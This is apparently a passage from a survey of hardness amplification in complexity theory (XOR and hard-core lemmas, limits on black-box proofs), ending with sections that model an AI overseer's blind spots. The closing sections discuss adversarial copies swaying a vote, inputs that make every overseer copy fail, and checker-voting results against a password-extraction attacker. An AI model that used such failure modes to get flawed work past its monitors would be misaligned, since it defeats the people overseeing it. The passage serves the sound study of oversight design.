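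Nested majorities of three do better, because a small change can tip the vote at every level. Nine levels use 19,683 copies of f and have a noise stability of 0.22. O'Donnell feeds many of these nested votes into the tribes function, which divides its inputs into groups and outputs 1 if some group is all 1s. With 22 groups of 5, the noise stability falls to 0.039, and with 709 groups of 10 it falls to about 0.004. The larger version uses about 140 million copies of f, and the square-root bound on the correlation is still 0.065.

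For a balanced function, one that is 1 on half of its inputs, O'Donnell's construction reduces the advantage to about 1/√m, where m is the new input length. No monotone combiner of independent copies can guarantee an advantage below about 1/m. The output of a monotone function of k bits always correlates with some of those bits, which keeps its noise stability above roughly 1/k. Each of the k copies takes at least one input bit, so m is at least k.

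### Guessing which copies to check

Healy and colleagues avoid this limit by generating the inputs from a seed whose length is proportional to n² and does not grow with the number of copies, k. This allows k to be much larger than m. For any constant c, setting k to a large enough power of m brings the advantage below 1/mᶜ.

Their generator again takes the XOR of two others. One is a design, which prevents small circuits from distinguishing f's answers from g's. The other is Nisan's generator for algorithms with little memory, which requires no unproved assumption. It is sufficient because a program can compute tribes by reading the values in order and remembering only its position, whether the current group has been all 1s so far, and whether any earlier group was all 1s. The circuits used to predict the new function may need far more memory, but only the design has to work against them.

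For an even smaller advantage, k must grow faster than any polynomial, so no efficient algorithm can evaluate f on all k inputs. Healy and colleagues point out that proving tribes outputs 1 only requires naming one group and proving that each of its values is 1. When k is a trillion, a group has about 35 members, so the proof involves about 35 values of f. The generator can compute any one of the k inputs without computing the others.

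The table compares the methods when f is hard for exponentially large circuits. It omits constants, including those in the exponents. The last column uses m = 10,000 and c = 3.

| Method | Stays in NP | Advantage at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donnell, independent inputs | yes | 1/√m | 0.01 |
| Healy and colleagues, short seed | yes | 1/mᶜ for any c | 10⁻¹² |
| Healy and colleagues, short seed and guessing | yes | 2^(−√m) | 10⁻³⁰ |
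| XOR, independent inputs | not known | 2^(−√m) | 10⁻³⁰ |
| XOR, Impagliazzo and Wigderson's seed | not known | 2^(−m) | 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ |

The gap between √m and m within NP comes from Nisan's generator, whose seed grows as n² when k is exponential in n. Healy and colleagues show that a generator with the same guarantee and a seed proportional to n would close the gap. L = BPL would not by itself imply that such a generator exists, because a simulation can depend on the algorithm it simulates, whereas a single generator must work for all of them.

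These results also require f to be balanced or very nearly balanced. If f is 1 on 60% of inputs, tribes with 22 groups of 5 outputs 1 about 83% of the time, and with 709 groups of 10 about 99% of the time, so more copies make the answer easier to guess. XOR does not have this problem, but Healy and colleagues prove that every monotone construction does if it uses f as a black box and is not given the fraction of inputs on which f is 1. Circuits can avoid the problem by storing that fraction and padding f with extra inputs until it is balanced, but a single program for all input lengths may have no way to find the fraction. Impagliazzo and Wigderson start from worst-case hardness within E, but no one knows how to do the same within NP.

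### Which kind of dependence is safe

Impagliazzo and Wigderson write that "total independence is not necessary" for the XOR lemma. Independent inputs work with any combiner that is sensitive enough to noise, but inputs generated from a short seed are dependent, and that dependence must be designed and proved to have the properties the particular combiner needs. For XOR, at least one input has to land in the hard core, and a walk makes that very likely. The output of tribes depends on which positions land in the hard core, so bounding the probability that they all miss it is not enough. Healy and colleagues therefore use Nisan's generator instead of the walk.

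## Counting the loss in circuit size

Every amplification theorem so far assumes that f is hard for circuits of size s but concludes that something is very hard only for smaller circuits. They must be smaller because the proof combines many of them into one circuit of size s.

Impagliazzo ended his 1995 paper by asking why such arguments never give "a real increase in the hardness in the problem". He wrote that if f is hard for circuits of a given size, the XOR of many copies should be hard for the same size.

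### A limit on one kind of proof

Lu and colleagues showed that any strongly black-box proof of the hard-core lemma loses a factor of at least about ln(1/δ)/γ² in circuit size. In such a proof, the large circuit for f uses the small circuits only by querying them. The bound matches the loss in the best known version of the lemma.

A different kind of proof might still do better, and in 2010 Trevisan asked whether the loss is inherent in the lemma. Showing that it is requires a function that is mildly hard for circuits of size s, even though for every dense set some much smaller circuit has advantage γ on that set. Lu and colleagues thought that proving such a function exists would require circuit lower bounds far beyond current methods. Blanc and colleagues point out that this is true only if the function must be explicit, because a counting argument can show that a suitable function exists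 without identifying it.

### Majority, one bit at a time

Blanc and colleagues first measure a predictor's size by the number of input bits it reads. Under this simpler measure, the majority function on k bits already shows that the loss is necessary.

When k is large, a predictor that reads half of the bits is right on only about 75% of inputs. Its best guess is the majority of the bits it reads. The unread half has the larger lead about half the time, and in half of those cases its majority is the opposite bit, so the guess is wrong about a quarter of the time.

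For every dense set, some single bit nevertheless has an advantage of order 1/√k, because inputs with near-ties are too rare to fill the set. The average correlation of the k bits with their majority equals the average lead of the majority over the minority, divided by k. For k = 10,001, that lead is at least about 32 on any set containing half of all inputs, so some bit has a correlation of at least 0.0032 on that set, or an advantage of 0.0016.

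So if γ is about 1/√k, the majority is mildly hard for predictors that read k/2 bits, but there is no dense set of inputs on which it is hard for predictors that read one bit. The number of bits falls by a factor of about 1/γ², the same factor as in the hard-core lemma.

### Making each bit expensive

Circuits can compute a majority with only a few gates per bit, so this example does not directly apply to them. Blanc and colleagues therefore use bits that each take many gates to compute. Their function takes k blocks of n bits and returns the majority of f1(X1), …, fk(Xk), where each fi is a different function that is 1 on half of its inputs. A circuit of roughly 2ⁿ/n gates can compute any one of these functions, which is enough for an advantage of order 1/√k on any dense set. But for some choice of the functions, a circuit that is right on more than 99% of inputs needs k times as many gates,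 up to a constant factor.

The difficult step is to rule out circuits that approximate all the fi instead of computing half of them exactly. Reaching correlation α with a random function takes only about α² times as many gates as computing it exactly, so approximating 100 functions with correlation 0.1 takes about as many gates as computing one. To show that this does not help, the proof considers each approximation and, with probability α², replaces it with an exact computation, and otherwise drops it. The expected number of gates stays the same, and the error at most doubles on average.

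The functions must differ from block to block. If every block uses the same function f, then by a theorem of Uhlig, a circuit of order 2ⁿ/n gates can compute the whole majority, so the extra copies add little to its size.

### A random function of a few bits

In Kumar's restatement for inputs of n bits, the result of Blanc and colleagues covers only sizes s between about 1/γ² and 2^(γ²n)/(γ²n). For n = 40 and γ = 0.1, the lower limit is 100 and the upper limit is about 3, so no size qualifies. Kumar's own proof covers almost every size up to the maximum, using a random function of the first k input bits.

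For k = 30, the table of f has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. With δ = 0.01, a given circuit is right on 99% of the entries for at most one function in 2^(987 million). By Impagliazzo's bound on the number of circuits, there are at most 2^(957 million) circuits of 19 million gates, so almost every f is 0.01-hard for that size.

A much smaller circuit can have a slight advantage over guessing. The inputs fall into groups of 1,024 that share their first 20 bits. Among 1,024 random answers, the more common answer leads by about 26 on average. A circuit that stores the more common answer for each group is therefore right on about 51.2% of inputs, and it needs only about 52,000 gates. In general, groups of about 1/γ² inputs give an advantage of order γ and shrink the table of stored answers by a factor of about 1/γ².

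This works for the uniform distribution, but the theorem must cover every candidate hard core. Removing the surplus answers from each group leaves 97.5% of all inputs, and the stored table is right on exactly half of them.

Kumar therefore chooses the circuit after the distribution.

- Take a family of small circuits P in which the outputs on any four inputs behave like independent coin flips when P is chosen at random. A polynomial of degree 3 with random coefficients over a finite field provides one.
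- Consider f ⊕ P instead of f. Whatever the distribution, each group has a sizeable surplus of one answer with probability at least 2/11.
- Fix a P for which groups with at least 2/11 of the total weight have such a surplus. Store the more common value of f ⊕ P in each group, and XOR it with P to predict f.

With groups of 1,024, this guarantees an advantage of at least 0.0016 under every distribution, dense or not. Computing P takes only about k² gates. Alexander Andreev, Andrea Clementi and José Rolim first proved the uniform-distribution case of the approximation result used in this step in 1997.

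Kumar proves that a factor of 1/γ² is necessary for every δ below 0.49, but the best version of the lemma loses ln(1/δ)/γ². The two agree up to a constant when δ is fixed, but the logarithm grows as δ shrinks, reaching about 14 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Kumar conjectures that the logarithm is necessary too. Lu and colleagues show only that a strongly black-box proof cannot remove it.

### The dream XOR lemma

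A proof of the XOR lemma that uses a hard core has the same loss in circuit size, but another proof might avoid it. Blanc and colleagues note that their result has no direct implication for the XOR lemma.

Levin's bound for k copies is pᵏ + ε, where p is the highest correlation that any circuit of size s has with f. The loss in circuit size grows with 1/ε, so to keep the loss polynomial in n, ε must be at least 1 over a polynomial in n.

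Goldreich and colleagues conjectured a "dream version" in which the loss stays polynomial in n even when the error term is a negligible function μ, meaning one that eventually falls below 1 over any polynomial. One of their examples is μ = 2^(−(log₂ n)²), which is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, when n = 1,024. For the same n, a loss of n³ would be a factor of about a billion, while a loss of 1/μ² would be a factor of about 10⁶⁰.

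An objection credited to Steven Rudich uses an oracle that takes a list of k inputs and a string r. For a fraction 2μ of the strings r, the oracle returns all k correct answers, and for the rest it returns nothing useful. A solver that tries one random r and guesses if the oracle fails has correlation 2μ with the XOR. But a circuit using the oracle to compute f(x) would need about 1/(2μ) queries to find a helpful r, which is far more than any polynomial. With this oracle available, f can stay hard while the dream bound fails for large k. No polynomial-size black-box proof can therefore establish the dream version, because polynomially many queries are too few to distinguish a solver with correlation 2μ from a useless one.

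Real circuits have no such oracle. *Refuting the Dream XOR Lemma via Ideal Obfuscation and Resettable MPC* (Badrinarayanan, Ishai and colleagues, 2022) gives candidate counterexamples that rely on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but learn little about how it works. In these examples, the advantage on the XOR never falls below a fixed negligible level, however many copies there are. One construction assumes an idealised form of obfuscation. The other uses a different obfuscation assumption to extend a known counterexample for direct products to XOR.

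### Viola's counterexample

In June 2026, Viola posted a counterexample that needs no unproved assumption. Each input has two halves, x and y, and a random matching π pairs up all possible values of y. The function is f(x, y) = x·π(y), the XOR of the bits of x at the positions where π(y) has a 1.

Given two inputs (x, y) and (x′, y′), the predictor for the XOR of their values outputs x·y′ ⊕ x′·y, which does not use π. If y′ is the partner of y, then π(y) = y′ and π(y′) = y, so the prediction is correct. Otherwise it is correct exactly half the time. The correlation is therefore the probability that y and y′ are partners.

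With 200-bit inputs, each half has 100 bits, so this correlation is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The predictor needs about 400 gates, counting each XOR as one. For a single copy, Viola shows that any given circuit has correlation much above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for very few matchings, so some matching keeps the correlation low for every circuit of a given size. For circuits of a million gates, the correlation with f is at most about 3 × 10⁻²³, ignoring constants. Squaring this gives about 10⁻⁴⁵, far below what the small predictor achieves on two copies.

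This is consistent with Levin's theorem. With an error term as small as 10⁻³⁰, the theorem applies only to circuits with less than one gate, even if f is hard for circuits with a million gates.

The dream version also allows an error of μ, which can be larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at this input length. Viola therefore uses a function that depends on only a logarithmic number of the n input bits. Its correlation with circuits of any chosen polynomial size is at most 1 over a polynomial. For every negligible μ and large enough n, the predictor uses only about log n gates and has correlation greater than p² + μ on two copies.

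The counterexample applies to general Boolean circuits and rules out the bound pᵏ + μ with a polynomial loss. It does not show that adding copies stops helping, because the correlation of Viola's predictor for k copies is roughly p^(k/2), which still falls exponentially. Read literally, the 1995 conjecture requires only some base below 1 in place of p, and a base of √p is compatible with this example. The conditional counterexamples from 2022 would contradict even that weaker bound if μ is below the level at which their advantage stops falling.

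Because x·y′ ⊕ x′·y is a polynomial of degree 2 modulo 2, the same example refutes an equally strong XOR lemma for low-degree polynomials. The failure is more severe for constant-depth circuits with a few majority gates, which have a correlation of about 1/√n with the XOR of n bits. For 100 bits, that is about 0.1. The XOR of 100 copies is the XOR of 10,000 bits, so the correlation is still about 0.01, whereas the lemma would imply about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

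### When many copies cost more

Shaltiel found a counterexample to the stronger claim that k copies are hard even for solvers with k times the resources. It applies to circuits and many other models, and it works because a solver can save effort on easy copies and use it on hard ones.

For example, let f be the XOR of 1,000 bits if three further marker bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree computes f by reading input bits one at a time. For a single copy, any tree that reads at most 999 bits errs on at least 1/16 of inputs. For 100 copies, a tree can read all 300 marker bits and then solve only the copies whose markers are all 1. On average there are 12.5 such copies, and the chance of more than 25 is below 1 in 1,000. A limit of 25,300 bits is therefore almost always enough, although solving the 100 copies separately could take 100,300.

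The saving disappears if we count the average number of questions instead of the maximum. One copy of this function takes 128 questions on average, and 100 copies take 12,800. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for every function and input distribution in *A strong direct sum theorem for distributional query complexity*. Up to logarithmic factors, the best way to get all k answers right with a constant error probability ε is to solve each copy separately with error of order ε/k.

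Their proof uses a hard-core measure for decision trees, which has the usual loss of ln(1/δ)/γ². But solving k copies multiplies the number of questions by k, which outweighs that loss when k is large enough. Ignoring constants, if δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, then to solve 46,000 copies correctly with probability much above 0.1, a solver needs 100 times as many questions as one that computes a single copy with error δ.

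The proof must also rule out a tree whose queries lead to a few very hard cases and many easy ones. Blanc and colleagues add up the hard core's remaining density over all k copies after the tree's last query. This total averages δk, which is 100 for 10,000 copies at δ = 0.01. They show that it falls to half its average with probability at most e^(−δk/8), or about four in a million here.

A solver that needs to succeed only with a small probability γ can still ask fewer questions. To solve k copies of the XOR of n bits, it can read all the bits with probability γ and none otherwise, which takes γkn questions on average. The average number of questions can therefore grow by a factor of at most order γk, whereas the theorem guarantees a factor of about γ²k. The best power of γ is unknown. For circuits, Blanc and colleagues suggest looking for a notion of average size that might avoid Shaltiel's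 counterexample in the same way.

### Counting revealed information

In communication complexity, Alice holds x, Bob holds y, and they exchange messages to compute F(x, y). The information complexity of F is the least information, in bits, that their messages must reveal to each other about the inputs. Sherstov (2026) proves in *Optimal XOR Lemmas for Information Complexity* that computing the XOR of k copies of F with error ε has k times the information complexity of computing one copy with error ε/k, up to a constant factor. This holds for every ε from 0 to 1/3 and every function defined on all input pairs, with one exception. An earlier lower bound by Pachara Sawettamalya and Huacheng Yu subtracted a term that grew with the input length, so it was trivial unless k was large enough.

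The exception is a function of the form a(x) ⊕ b(y). Alice can announce the XOR of her k values of a, and Bob the XOR of his k values of b. These announcements reveal at most two bits, no matter how large k is.

The theorem concerns solvers that are right most of the time. In this model, Alice and Bob can gain a slight advantage over guessing while revealing almost no information, so Yao's usual form of the lemma fails. For example, with k copies, Alice can reveal all her inputs with probability 2^(1−k), in which case Bob announces the answer. Otherwise, they output a shared coin flip. They are right with probability 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. For 30 copies with 1,000 bits each for Alice, this reveals less than 0.0001 bits on average.

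To prove the theorem, Sherstov repeatedly splits a protocol for many copies into two protocols for half as many, whose errors add up to at most 4/3 of the original error. If the original protocol handles 1,024 copies with an error of 10%, ten rounds of splitting give protocols for one copy with an average error of at most 0.17%. The minimax theorem then gives a protocol with an error of at most 0.35% on every input, and a majority vote over three independent runs reduces this to below 0.004%. The vote works because the protocol's mistakes depend on fresh coin flips, whereas a circuit that is wrong on a fixed set of inputs would make the same mistake in all three runs.

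## Checking what the combiner must be able to compute

Lu and colleagues' limit covers only black-box proofs of the hard-core lemma, and Levin's proof of the XOR lemma doesn't use a hard core. In *Hardness Amplification Proofs Require Majority*, Shaltiel and Viola (2010) proved a limit that applies with or without a hard core. A black-box proof that chooses all its queries in advance must make about ln(1/δ)/γ² queries to turn a mildly hard function into one with advantage at most γ, and it must in effect compute a majority vote on about 1/γ bits. Later work extended the result to proofs that choose queries based on earlier answers.

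### Black-box proofs

An amplification proof defines a harder function F from f, such as the XOR of k copies, and shows that a good circuit for F would give a good circuit for f. In a black-box proof, the same reduction works for every f. The reduction is a circuit that takes an input x of f and can query a solver for F. For every f and every solver that is correct on at least a 1/2 + γ fraction of F's inputs, there must be an advice string with which the reduction computes f correctly on at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs. The advice may depend arbitrarily on f and the solver. Apart from the advice, the reduction's only access to the solver is through queries, and it must work even if no small circuit computes the solver.

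Replacing each query with a copy of the solver's circuit gives an ordinary circuit for f, so a reduction with q queries loses at least a factor of q in circuit size.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose γ and δ are both 0.01. Shaltiel and Viola choose f at random and compare two solvers for F. On each input, independently, the first solver is right with probability 51% and the second with probability 50%. The first has an advantage of about 0.01, so a reduction that uses it must compute f correctly on 99% of inputs. The second solver's answers contain no information about f, so a reduction that uses it is right only about half the time.

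Fix f and a typical x. If the reduction chooses its queries in advance, the correct answers are fixed too, and only the solver's mistakes vary. The reduction's output then depends on q coin tosses, where heads means the solver is right. The output equals f(x) about 99% of the time if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, and about half the time if the coin is fair. The reduction therefore distinguishes the two coins.

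The best such test counts the heads. In q tosses, the expected number of heads differs by 0.01q between the two coins, while the standard deviation is about √q/2. After 1,000 tosses, the biased coin has a majority of heads only 74% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 13,500 tosses. In general, the number of tosses needed is of order ln(1/δ)/γ², which is about 46,000 here, ignoring constants. If f is 0.01-hard for circuits with a billion gates, a black-box proof can show that F is this hard only for circuits of up to about 22,000 gates, again ignoring constants. Klivans and Servedio's version of the hard-core lemma gives an XOR lemma that matches the bound up to a constant factor.

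The query bound assumes that δ is at most 1/3, so it does not apply to functions that are already hard to predict. Viola's random threshold reduces a correlation of 0.01 to 0.0003 with a size loss of about 46,000, far less than the 1/γ² of about 44 million for the final advantage γ = 0.00015. His reduction only has to predict f with a correlation just above 0.01, which takes far fewer tosses than predicting f correctly on 99% of inputs.

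### From coin tosses to a majority vote

Sampling positions at random, with repetition, from a string of 100 bits shows why the reduction must be able to compute majority. If the string has exactly 50 ones, the sampled bits behave like tosses of a fair coin. If it has 49 ones, they behave like tosses of a coin that gives 0 with probability 51%. A test that distinguishes the two coins therefore also distinguishes strings with 50 ones from strings with 49. Shaltiel and Viola credit this idea to Madhu Sudan.

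One such test is not enough to compute majority, because the XOR of the bits also distinguishes 49 ones from 50 but gives the same answer for 48 and 50. The reduction must also work for solvers with larger advantages (0.02, 0.03 and so on), which gives a separate test for each smaller number of ones. The rest of the construction takes three steps.

- Repeat each test many times and combine the results. Rough counting is enough for this, because the test behaves very differently on the two kinds of string.
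- Take the AND of the 50 tests. The result is 1 for strings with exactly 50 ones and 0 for strings with fewer.
- Run this circuit on the original string and on the strings obtained by setting the first bit to 0, the first two bits to 0, and so on, then take the OR of the results. If the string has at least 50 ones, the number of ones falls by at most one at a time, so one of these strings has exactly 50. If it has fewer than 50, none of them does.

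The result is the majority of 100 bits, with ties counted as 1. All the added parts have constant depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output does not grow with the input length. So if the reduction has constant depth, the majority circuit does too.

### Circuits that cannot count

General circuits can compute a majority vote with few gates, but constant-depth circuits need a number of gates exponential in some power of the number of bits, even if they can use XOR gates and their gates can take any number of inputs.

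The reduction becomes part of the circuit for f, so if f is hard only for constant-depth circuits, the reduction must have constant depth too. It can still count approximately, for example to distinguish strings with 60% ones from strings with 40%. With polynomial size, this is enough to lower the advantage to 1 over a power of log n, but not to the 1/n that Nisan's construction of pseudorandom generators requires.

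Shaltiel and Viola call this "lose-lose" because amplification fails for the classes with known explicit lower bounds and works for classes where none are known. The table is current as of 2018.

| Constant-depth circuits with | Known explicit hard function | Black-box amplification to advantage 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and NOT gates | XOR of all the bits, already close to guessing | impossible |
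| XOR gates as well | number of ones modulo 3, with a constant error rate | impossible |
| one majority gate | XOR of all the bits, with a constant error rate | beyond known lower bounds |
| any number of majority gates | none | possible |

According to Shaltiel's *Is it possible to improve Yao's XOR lemma* (2022), the best explicit bound on the advantage for circuits with XOR gates was about 1/√n. Alexander Razborov proved it in 1987.

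Circuits with one majority gate can compute majority, so the obstacle for them is the number of queries. A reduction with q queries contains q copies of the solver, each with its own majority gate. Reaching an advantage of 1/n takes about n² queries, so f would have to be hard for circuits with about n² majority gates. In 2010, known methods could prove hardness only against circuits whose number of majority gates was polynomial in log n.

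Adam Klivans used the same fact constructively in 2001. He started from the known result that constant-depth circuits with one majority gate often get the XOR of their input bits wrong. XORing the outputs of several copies of this function gives the XOR of all their input bits, which is the same function on a longer input. Because a reduction needs only one majority gate, he concluded that constant-depth circuits without majority gates have almost no advantage over random guessing on this function.

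Pseudorandom generators with small error also require majority. In *Constant-error pseudorandomness proofs from hardness require majority*, Viola (2018) extended this to constant error for a typical class of constructions.

### XOR in the problem, majority in the proof

XOR and majority are both combiners, but XOR combines k values of f to make the harder problem F, while majority combines the solver's answers to recover one value of f. The reduction needs majority however F is built, because the coin argument does not use the definition of F.

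The direct product needs no majority vote. The planting proof gives a way to recognise when the solver is probably right, so one such answer is enough. If the solver gets whole lists right with probability α, about ln(1/δ)/α queries suffice, or 460 for α = δ = 0.01, and a small constant-depth circuit can make them. So when a proof derives the XOR lemma from the direct product, the majority vote must come in the step from the direct product to XOR, which usually uses the Goldreich–Levin theorem.

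*Query Complexity in Errorless Hardness Amplification* (Watson, 2013) shows how many extra queries undetected mistakes require. Its solvers may answer "don't know" but are never wrong. Suppose a solver answers 2% of questions about the XOR correctly and flips a coin on the rest, which gives it an advantage of 0.01. If it instead says "don't know" on the rest, about 1,060 queries are enough to compute f on 99% of inputs without mistakes, provided the XOR has at least 7,400 copies. The number of queries grows as 1/γ instead of 1/γ², because one answer other than "don't know" is enough.

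### Advice and adaptive queries

Advice complicates the coin argument because it can contain information about the solver's mistakes. If the advice is *a* bits long, some advice string works for at least about a 2⁻ᵃ fraction of all patterns of mistakes. Shaltiel and Viola fix this string and consider only those patterns. The mistakes are no longer independent, but outside a small set of inputs, any *q* of them are still almost independent. This is enough for the argument if the reduction chooses its queries in advance.

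Grinberg, Shaltiel and Viola (2018), in *Indistinguishability by adaptive procedures with advice*, give an example of what can go wrong with adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers. Suppose 20 noise bits encode a position in a list of about a million other noise bits, and the bit at that position is always 0. An adaptive procedure reads the 20 bits and then checks the bit they point to, so 21 queries reveal that the noise is not fully random. A procedure that chooses its queries in advance would have to read a large share of the list.

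Artemenko and Shaltiel (2012), in *Lower bounds on the query complexity of non-uniform and adaptive reductions*, proved the first lower bound on the number of queries for reductions that are adaptive and use advice. The bound is of order 1/γ, or 100 queries in the running example instead of 46,000. The proof extends Rudich's oracle argument, using a solver that outputs "don't know" on most inputs. They also show that if a reduction designed for one particular f makes far fewer than 1/γ queries, a small circuit can compute f almost as accurately without the solver, so f was not hard.

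Grinberg and colleagues later proved both original bounds for adaptive reductions with advice. They fix a few noise bits to chosen values so that q queries cannot distinguish the remaining noise from independent bits. In the example, fixing the 20 bits and the bit they point to is enough. *Query complexity lower bounds* (2024) extends the query bound to error-correcting codes with much longer codewords. These include the Hadamard code, for which the Goldreich–Levin algorithm matches the bound.

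Shimizu and Yasunaga extend the query bound to functions with values modulo a prime p, again allowing adaptive queries. Suppose a solver is right with probability (1 + ε)/p, compared with 1/p for a random guess. Guessing q times gives about q/p right answers, with a standard deviation of about √(q/p). The solver adds εq/p right answers, which stand out from this random variation only if q is well above p/ε². The full bound on the number of queries is of order p ln(1/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, that is about 23,000 queries for p = 2 and 1.2 million for p = 101, ignoring constants. For p = 2, ε is twice the advantage, so the result agrees with the earlier bound up to a constant factor.

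### Using the solver's efficiency

The solver in the coin argument makes independent random mistakes on very many inputs, so almost certainly no small circuit computes it. But to prove the XOR lemma, a reduction only has to work for solvers that are small circuits. In his comments on Shaltiel's paper, Oded Goldreich calls this a serious critique of black-box limits.

Some reductions for related problems do rely on the solver's efficiency. Dan Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma found one in 2007 for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In 2018, Hirahara found others for variants of the problem of finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function. Both results seem to avoid known limits on black-box reductions.

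Shaltiel asked whether the same approach could improve the XOR lemma, and found that a large class of such reductions cannot improve it. He replaces the noisy solver with an efficient one. His function f depends on only a few input bits, so a moderately large circuit can compute it, but circuits the size of the reduction cannot predict it well. The noise is generated from a short random seed, and the bits in any moderately large group of noise bits are independent of each other. A constant-depth circuit with XOR gates can compute this solver, but the reduction still needs as many queries as before and a majority vote.

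This solver is polynomially larger than the reduction, so the result does not rule out reductions that are larger than the solvers they handle. For example, a reduction with a billion gates might work only for solvers with at most a million gates. Shaltiel suggests this may indicate what kind of reduction to look for, although Hirahara's reduction does not require the solver to be smaller than the reduction.

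A proof could also use special properties of one function. Shaltiel's argument chooses f to suit the construction, so it does not cover a reduction that works only for a particular f and only for efficient solvers. Artemenko and Shaltiel's bound covers particular functions, but only for reductions that also work for inefficient solvers.

These limits, unlike Viola's counterexample to the dream XOR lemma, concern methods of proof and leave open whether the functions are hard. Johan Håstad proved directly in 1987 that constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates have almost no advantage on the XOR of their input bits. For circuits that also have XOR gates, it was still open in 2022 whether the XOR lemma holds with an advantage as small as 1/n.

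## Modelling an AI overseer's blind spots as a hard-core set

The hard-core lemma holds for any class of yes-or-no predictors, including calls to an AI model, so it could be used to describe the weaknesses of an AI overseer, a model that checks the work of people or other AI systems. For example, an overseer might decide whether a proposed code change is safe. Developers can call it several times and combine its verdicts, but this helps only on questions that most of the calls get right.

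In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend), described two separate problems. Reliability amplification deals with an agent that occasionally fails at random, and security amplification with inputs on which the agent fails consistently.

### Three copies of a usually sound agent

Christiano was considering how to build a capable agent by combining many copies of a weaker one. If each copy fails 1% of the time and a single failure spoils the result, a combination of ten copies fails almost 10% of the time, and a combination of ten of those groups fails 63% of the time. Reliability amplification is meant to offset this by turning an agent that usually behaves well into one that fails much less often.

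His procedure draws three copies, each of which acts as an adversary with probability ε and is sound otherwise. The copies discuss the task, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The procedure then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

For ε = 1%, two or more of the three copies are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time. If the procedure picked a proposal at random, it would choose a bad copy's proposal 1% of the time, no better than a single copy. The improvement depends on sound copies recognising each other's good proposals. If they always do, the failure rate falls from ε to order ε². Christiano thought a reduction by a constant factor was more likely in general.

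Schapire's vote of three and Christiano's procedure have the same formula for their error bounds, but Schapire's method depends on reweighting the inputs, while Christiano's depends on the copies failing independently.

### What the vote requires

Sound copies must be able to agree on good answers. In Christiano's example, a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the 100 at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

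The copies' abilities must also be roughly balanced. A bad copy that is much more capable than the other two may influence the discussion too much. Even if its own proposal loses, its vote can decide between the other two proposals, and it may favour one with a flaw that the other copies can't see. At least one of the three copies is bad about 3% of the time, so the vote could be less reliable than a single copy.

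On tasks with several steps, the copies also have to develop a shared plan that any of them can continue. Otherwise, three sound copies may propose three different first steps, each from a different plan. After the vote, only one copy has the plan behind the chosen step, and if that copy later fails, the other two can't take over. Developing a shared plan takes time that the copies could otherwise spend on the task.

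A more recent method does not require copies to agree on one answer. In Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, one model generates a response and several calls to a checker vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few checkers approve, the generator tries again. In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer, and its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers and a minimum of four approvals, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost.

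In a second test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from an attacker. The same rule reduced its failure rate from 22% to 3.2%, compared with the 2.2% predicted from the checkers' average approval rates. Watts and Sokol explain that such predictions tend to be too low because checkers approve some bad responses more often than others.

They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with the amount of checking if some good response has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Without this condition, more checking can raise the failure rate. Suppose 99% of responses are good and checkers approve them 80% of the time, while the other 1% are bad and checkers approve them 90% of the time. If 50 checkers must all approve, about 78% of accepted responses are bad. Requiring fewer approvals does less damage, but no threshold brings the failure rate below 1%.

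### Questions on which voting makes matters worse

A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it increases the error rate on questions where the agent usually fails. If each copy is independently wrong 80% of the time on some question, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 89.6% of the time.

This can cancel almost all of the improvement. For example, two agents might each fail about 5% of the time on average. The first fails 5% of the time on every question, and a majority vote of three copies reduces this to 0.7%. The second fails 80% of the time on one question in 20 and 1% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of three copies reduces its average failure rate only to 4.5%, and a vote of very many copies raises it back to about 5%.

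Voting can work extremely well when no such questions occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system called a small language model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 calls on every move, the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%. But if the model gets a move right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the rule picks the right answer only 23% of the time. The system made no errors, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

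Christiano's model of reliability assumes that no such questions exist. It requires a sound copy to behave well on every input, so failure depends on which copy the procedure draws, not on the question.

### Security amplification

Christiano uses the word "attack" for an input that makes every copy fail, such as a particular phrase or a persuasive but wrong argument. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy.

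He measures the complexity of an input by how rarely it comes up when a careful person picks queries at random. An input that comes up once in 1,000 picks has a complexity of about 10 bits. He proposes splitting each input into simpler pieces so that no copy has to see the whole. A copy that fails whenever it reads a certain sentence might still be able to process the words one at a time. This works only if the pieces can be made simpler than the simplest attack on a single copy.

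Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack on a careful human overseer, but he did not feel safe assuming this of 10³⁰ queries. Splitting inputs also has a drawback, because some skills do not divide into parts. For example, a group translates badly if no member may read a whole sentence. Christiano later added that his particular method of splitting inputs could not work on its own.

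### Prompts as predictors

Reliability amplification assumes that no question is especially hard, while security amplification deals with rare inputs on which every copy fails. The hard-core lemma covers the case in between, where an overseer makes a moderate number of mistakes on unknown inputs. The following application to prompts is an illustration, not a published result.

The setup has one model and a fixed set of prompts, such as 20 different instructions for reviewing code. Each prompt turns the model into a predictor that takes a question and returns yes or no. If the answers vary from call to call, each setting of the random number generator counts as a separate predictor. The target function gives the correct verdict on each question, and the inputs follow the distribution of questions the overseer normally receives.

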